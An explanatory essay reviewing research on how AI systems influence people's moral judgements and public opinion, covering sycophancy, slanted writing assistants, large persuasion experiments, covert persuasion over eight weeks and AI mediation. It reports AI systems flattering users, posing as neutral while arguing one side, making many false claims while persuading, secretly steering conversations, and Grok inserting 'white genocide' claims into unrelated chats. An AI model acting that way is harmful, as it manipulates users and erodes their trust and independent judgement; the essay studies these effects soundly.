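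The experiments compare flattery only with criticism, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. A group that got no reply would have avoided that problem.

It's also debatable how much agreement counts as too much. In a letter to *Science* quoted by Simanaitis Says (2026), the biologist Shaoshuai Meng called sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on signals from users. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that the right human comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play. For their comparison, they used strangers with no stake in the quarrel, because many users treat AI as a neutral outsider. They leave open whether close friends would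 agree with the user more often than strangers do or be more willing to say something unwelcome.

### When a changed judgement is an improvement

Machine advice can influence a person's moral judgement without harming it. Suppose a doctor plans to give a kidney to patient B rather than patient A, then learns from a model that B's body would almost certainly reject it. If the doctor checks this and switches to A, the advice has improved the decision. The same switch would be no improvement if the doctor made it only because the advice was confidently worded.

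A change in moral judgement can be an improvement because the new verdict is better or because the person understands the reasons better. Landes and colleagues, like Hills, worry mainly about understanding, but their results should also concern anyone who cares only about verdicts. Deference leads to better verdicts only if people defer more to reliable advisers than to unreliable ones, but their participants followed a chatbot that had just recommended interpretive dance as readily as one that had been consistently sensible.

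The trolley experiments raise a similar concern, whichever answer is right. Participants were randomly assigned advice and their verdicts largely followed it, so many of those who reached the right answer did so by luck. This was equally true when the advice supposedly came from a moral adviser. People seem to be no more gullible with machines than with other people, but chatbots are much easier to consult late at night.

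Teng and colleagues' chatbot is a harder case because it brought up considerations that matter, such as whether the manager was under pressure. Someone who had never thought about that might judge more wisely afterwards. But the chatbot, which presented itself as neutral, chose its points according to the participant's rating rather than the facts of the case. It would argue for excusing the manager with one participant and for condemning him with another, so each heard only one side of the argument.

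Making amends isn't always an improvement either. In the imagined quarrels, many strangers had judged the person to be at fault, which is some reason to think an apology was due. But in the real conflicts, nobody had heard the other side. Some participants may have been in the right, and the critical model's responses may have led them to apologize to someone who had treated them badly.

A better study of flattery would include both people who were in the right and people who were in the wrong, as decided by judges who had heard both sides. Suppose that, without advice, half of each group would apologize. A good adviser might raise this to 80 per cent among those in the wrong and lower it to 20 per cent among those in the right. An adviser that raised it to 80 per cent in both groups would have made people more apologetic without improving their judgement. The researchers could also ask the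 other person in each quarrel a few months later whether things had got better.

For dilemmas with no agreed answer, researchers can test whether people have understood a reason or merely adopted a conclusion. They could show participants the best argument for the other side and see whether they keep their new judgement. They could also give participants new cases to judge without the chatbot. Someone who has learned from the manager's case that pressure can excuse a person should be more lenient with a nurse who broke a rule under pressure, but not with one who broke it out of laziness. Someone who has only picked up the chatbot's leniency would probably excuse both.

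## How AI systems affect public opinion

A chatbot can change many people's minds without changing public opinion. If it persuades 100 supporters of Patient A that the kidney should go to Patient B, and 100 supporters of B that it should go to A, a poll would give the same result as before.

An effect on public preferences is a lasting change in what a population favours. Most people may move towards one side, or their views may become more alike or further apart while the average stays the same. If a few hundred volunteers answer a question differently ten minutes after reading some advice, that may suggest an effect on public preferences is possible, but it isn't yet one.

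To show that an AI system shifts public opinion, a study has to measure how many people encounter the system's view in ordinary life and how often. It needs a comparison group, because news and elections also change opinions, and it has to run long enough to distinguish lasting changes from temporary ones. It also has to add up opinion changes in both directions to find the net shift.

Most experiments measure little beyond how far a conversation with an AI system moves the people who have it, and a large effect on them can mean only a small change in public opinion. Suppose a conversation moves people 10 points on a 100-point scale of support for a policy, 5 per cent of the population has such a conversation, and 40 per cent of the effect lasts. Average support then changes by 0.2 points (10 × 0.05 × 0.4), or not at all if half the conversations push equally hard the other way.

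### Writing assistants with a built-in slant

An AI system can influence people's opinions without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The slant showed in what these people wrote, as judged by 500 independent readers, and in their answers to a survey afterwards.

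Mor Naaman, who worked on that study, published a larger one with Williams-Ceci and colleagues in March 2026. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments in which over 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether felons should be allowed to vote. If someone writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", an AI assistant might complete the sentence with an argument that the penalty violates the Eighth Amendment. On a five-point scale, people who saw the slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the position the suggestions favored than people who wrote without them. The effect also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions, so reading them was apparently enough to cause it.

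About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". A disclaimer like those on commercial chatbots did not protect people, and The Transmitter reports that warning them beforehand or debriefing them afterwards made no difference either. A general warning may be of little use to someone who thinks the particular suggestion is fair.

The experiments don't show that an ordinary writing assistant would change the result of an election, although Naaman points out that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide one, which is true if it is close. In the experiments, the researchers chose the topics, made the assistant push consistently in one direction, and asked for people's views soon after they finished writing. A commercial assistant might have a weaker slant, and most people use one for emails unrelated to topics like the death penalty.

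### Large experiments on policy issues

The largest experiments on AI persuasion used conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 adults in Britain each talked to one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

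A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1. These are average movements along a scale, so 10 points doesn't mean one person in ten changed sides. A month after the first study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

A model's size mattered less than its later training. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training adds about 1.6 points to a model's effect on opinions. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the March 2025 version, shifted opinions by only 8.6 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade a participant most, then sent the one it picked. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9.

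Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds, was less effective than the plain instruction.

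Adding an argument made no difference in the trolley experiments, where readers already had all the facts. But few people know the details of rail policy, so a model that can produce 25 factual claims in nine minutes has an advantage on that subject.

Many of those claims were wrong. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 per cent of its claims, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Yet a model told to invent evidence was no more persuasive than one told to use real evidence, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. Someone whose opinion changed after such a conversation may have learned false information as well as true.

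Later studies have extended this work. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, finds sizeable effects on both political behaviour and attitudes in experiments that included petitions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares how persuasive four newer models are on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. Participants reported their views immediately afterwards, and Claude models tended to be the most persuasive.

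All these studies paid people to discuss a topic with a model instructed to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled political conversation with a chatbot.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to influence its users could presumably do so more subtly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well such subtler influence would work.

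Researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used the same service without these instructions. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

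| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Estimated shift in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The shift of 1 point in the hypothetical vote could easily be due to chance.

One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the subject. This happened even though the researchers had chosen an issue related to work and money, paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and, after five weeks, added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities.

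However, more exposure didn't seem to change opinions much more. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. A passing mention is also weaker than a debate, as the sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

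The comparison in the table somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many of the hidden arguments were weeks old. If its effect faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 within a month, which is still about four times the effect of the hidden arguments.

The study also doesn't measure an overall shift in opinion. The chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, so even a large effect would mostly have brought the two sides closer. A company with a political aim would push everyone in the same direction. It might lose users, since people in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

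In real use, politics seems to come up even less often. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. About 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75 per cent.

An experiment on hidden persuasion could produce many more openings if it concerned a moral question such as family duties rather than basic income. Users may already want to talk about a quarrel with their sister, so the AI system would not have to steer the conversation there. Teng and colleagues found some change in individuals' moral ratings two weeks after short conversations, but their study was far too small to show what would happen to a population.

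### AI mediation in group discussions

Some researchers want to use AI to help people agree. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) begins with the rules for allocating kidneys in the United States. In the early 2000s, people objected that the rules might discriminate against some groups and neglect medical urgency. A new algorithm, introduced after public consultations, weighed ten factors. Doctors and patients' groups praised it, but the process took 20 years.

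In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a much faster method, the Habermas Machine (named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas), with 5,734 participants. Each member of a small group writes their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winners. Members vote, write criticisms, and vote again on revised statements. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

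Participants preferred the AI-written statements to ones by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. In a sample that matched the British population, separate groups moved in the same direction on some topics. That is closer to a shift in public opinion than agreement within each group, which could also happen if the groups moved in opposite directions.

The method doesn't seem to have drowned out minorities. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions by how many people held them, and the revised statements gave minorities somewhat more than their proportional share. The developers could change this balance by choosing a different voting rule, so they have a good deal of influence over what counts as common ground.

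Discussion can bring people's opinions closer together without AI. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports on 391 groups of three who discussed an American policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some participants talked to a chatbot that asked neutral questions about their reasons, some answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. During the discussion, the gap between each group's most extreme opinions, on a seven-point scale, narrowed by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after the writing and 0.37 after the video.

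Li and colleagues tested whether each gap had narrowed, but not whether the three gaps narrowed by different amounts, so the chatbot's apparent advantage may be due to chance. Over the whole study, individuals changed their opinions by about the same amount whichever preparation they had. The chatbot seems to have made some of that change happen before the discussion. It also improved the quality of the discussion in groups whose members disagreed.

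One-to-one conversations can also reduce division. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment in which Walter gave GPT-4o a list of arguments for moderate views on American support for Ukraine. Six minutes of conversation made participants less polarized, and a weaker effect remained a month later. However, only some people responded, and their feelings about the other side changed little.

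Whether less division is an improvement depends on how people come to agree. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself never made consensus the goal of deliberation. A committee that allocates kidneys could unanimously endorse the statement that "every patient deserves fair consideration" and still disagree about whether a patient's dependants should count. A system that searches for statements people will endorse may favour vague ones like this. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a different standard, which compares how people's views change after talking to a model with how they changed in deliberative polls, where participants discuss the same proposals with one another. A similar change would be some evidence that the model had helped people think rather than just pushed them.

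Field trials are only beginning. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a randomized experiment in Finland in spring 2026, in which about 400 students discussed the use of AI in universities. The experiment varied whether students used AI to learn about the topic and whether AI helped combine their views. The conference abstract gives no results.

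### The values Claude expresses

Experiments show how a model can affect people when it is given particular instructions. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values expressed in ordinary use, starting with 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that called for some interpretation as well as facts. To protect privacy, they had Claude read the conversations and label the values in them.

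Claude expressed 3,307 different values, but a few were very common. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9 per cent and transparency in 17.4 per cent. The most common value among users, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8 per cent.

This does not show that Claude has narrower moral views than its users. The researchers labelled values that Claude stated or implied, but for users they counted only values stated outright, again for privacy. More than half of the conversations contained no user values by this measure. Claude's most common values also describe how to do a job well, and two people who both want clear and thorough advice about their dying father can still disagree completely about what to do.

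Claude supported users' values in about 43 per cent of the conversations studied and resisted them in 5.4 per cent. It typically resisted most strongly when users wanted something harmful. In about a fifth of supportive exchanges, it expressed the same value the user had. If such responses reinforce what people already think, widespread use could preserve moral differences or even deepen them.

The data can't show whether Claude affects public opinion, because Huang and colleagues did not record what users believed before or after a conversation, follow them over time or compare them with people who don't use Claude. They also didn't record whether the user or Claude mentioned a value first, so when both expressed the same value, Claude may have been agreeing with the user or the user may have picked it up from Claude.

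### Are moral views becoming more alike?

Naaman told Science News that AI can end up "homogenizing our words and creativity, but also our thoughts". Applied to moral views, the argument has four steps:

1. Huge numbers of people consult a small number of models.
2. These models favour a narrow range of values.
3. People who use the models move towards those values.
4. Text written with the models' help becomes training data for later models, which narrows the range further.

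There is strong evidence that many people use AI systems. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) puts the number of people who draft and refine text with AI in the hundreds of millions. A handful of companies supply the best-known chatbots.

There is moderate evidence that AI models' values are narrow. In Russo and colleagues' study of everyday conflicts, models drew on far fewer values than people did. *IssueBench* (2025) tests models with about 2.5 million realistic requests for help writing about 212 political issues. On a subset of 20 issues, all the models leaned towards the same side of American opinion. But these are mostly default answers, and users can ask for a different perspective. Companies can also give their models different political slants, and the views of people who use rival chatbots could then grow further apart.

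It is much less certain that ordinary use moves people towards a model's values. The persuasion experiments show that this can happen when a model is instructed to persuade, and the writing experiments show that it can happen without open argument. In the eight-week study, however, hidden persuasion had very little effect. Other findings suggest that people's views may not converge. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies made people surer that they were right, which would strengthen the views they already had. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, found that chatbots seemed to persuade people with moderate views more than those with extreme views, who sometimes became more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them.

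What people write could also become more alike while their private views stay the same. Suppose a thousand people with different opinions on assisted dying use the same assistant to write to their newspaper, and it softens all their letters in the same way. Readers would see more agreement than there is. They might then adjust their own views to fit in, but the writing experiments did not test this because they measured the attitudes of writers, not readers.

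The evidence is weakest for a feedback loop through training data. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the system disagreed, and using a biased system made their own judgements more biased. This suggests that people can pick up a machine's bias, but judging faces is very different from judging whether euthanasia is wrong. For the loop to work, people's writing would have to carry the models' values into the next training set, and the next models would have to retain those values. Developers may prevent this, deliberately or not, because they select their training text and then train the model further on examples and ratings.

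No study appears to have measured whether AI use has made a whole population's moral views more alike. The eight-week experiment is the longest controlled test of AI persuasion in everyday use described here, and it covered one economic policy. To test this directly, researchers would ask the same large sample of people the same moral questions every year and record how much they use AI, for what, and which model. The researchers would need to compare the spread of the answers as well as the averages. They would also need to separate the effect of AI from the differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't, perhaps by studying places that gained access at different times.

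A small effect of AI systems on public opinion would be hard to detect. If opinion is evenly divided, reliably detecting a difference of 1 percentage point between two populations takes about 39,000 respondents in each. Most opinion polls question one or two thousand people, so they could easily miss a shift large enough to decide a close referendum.
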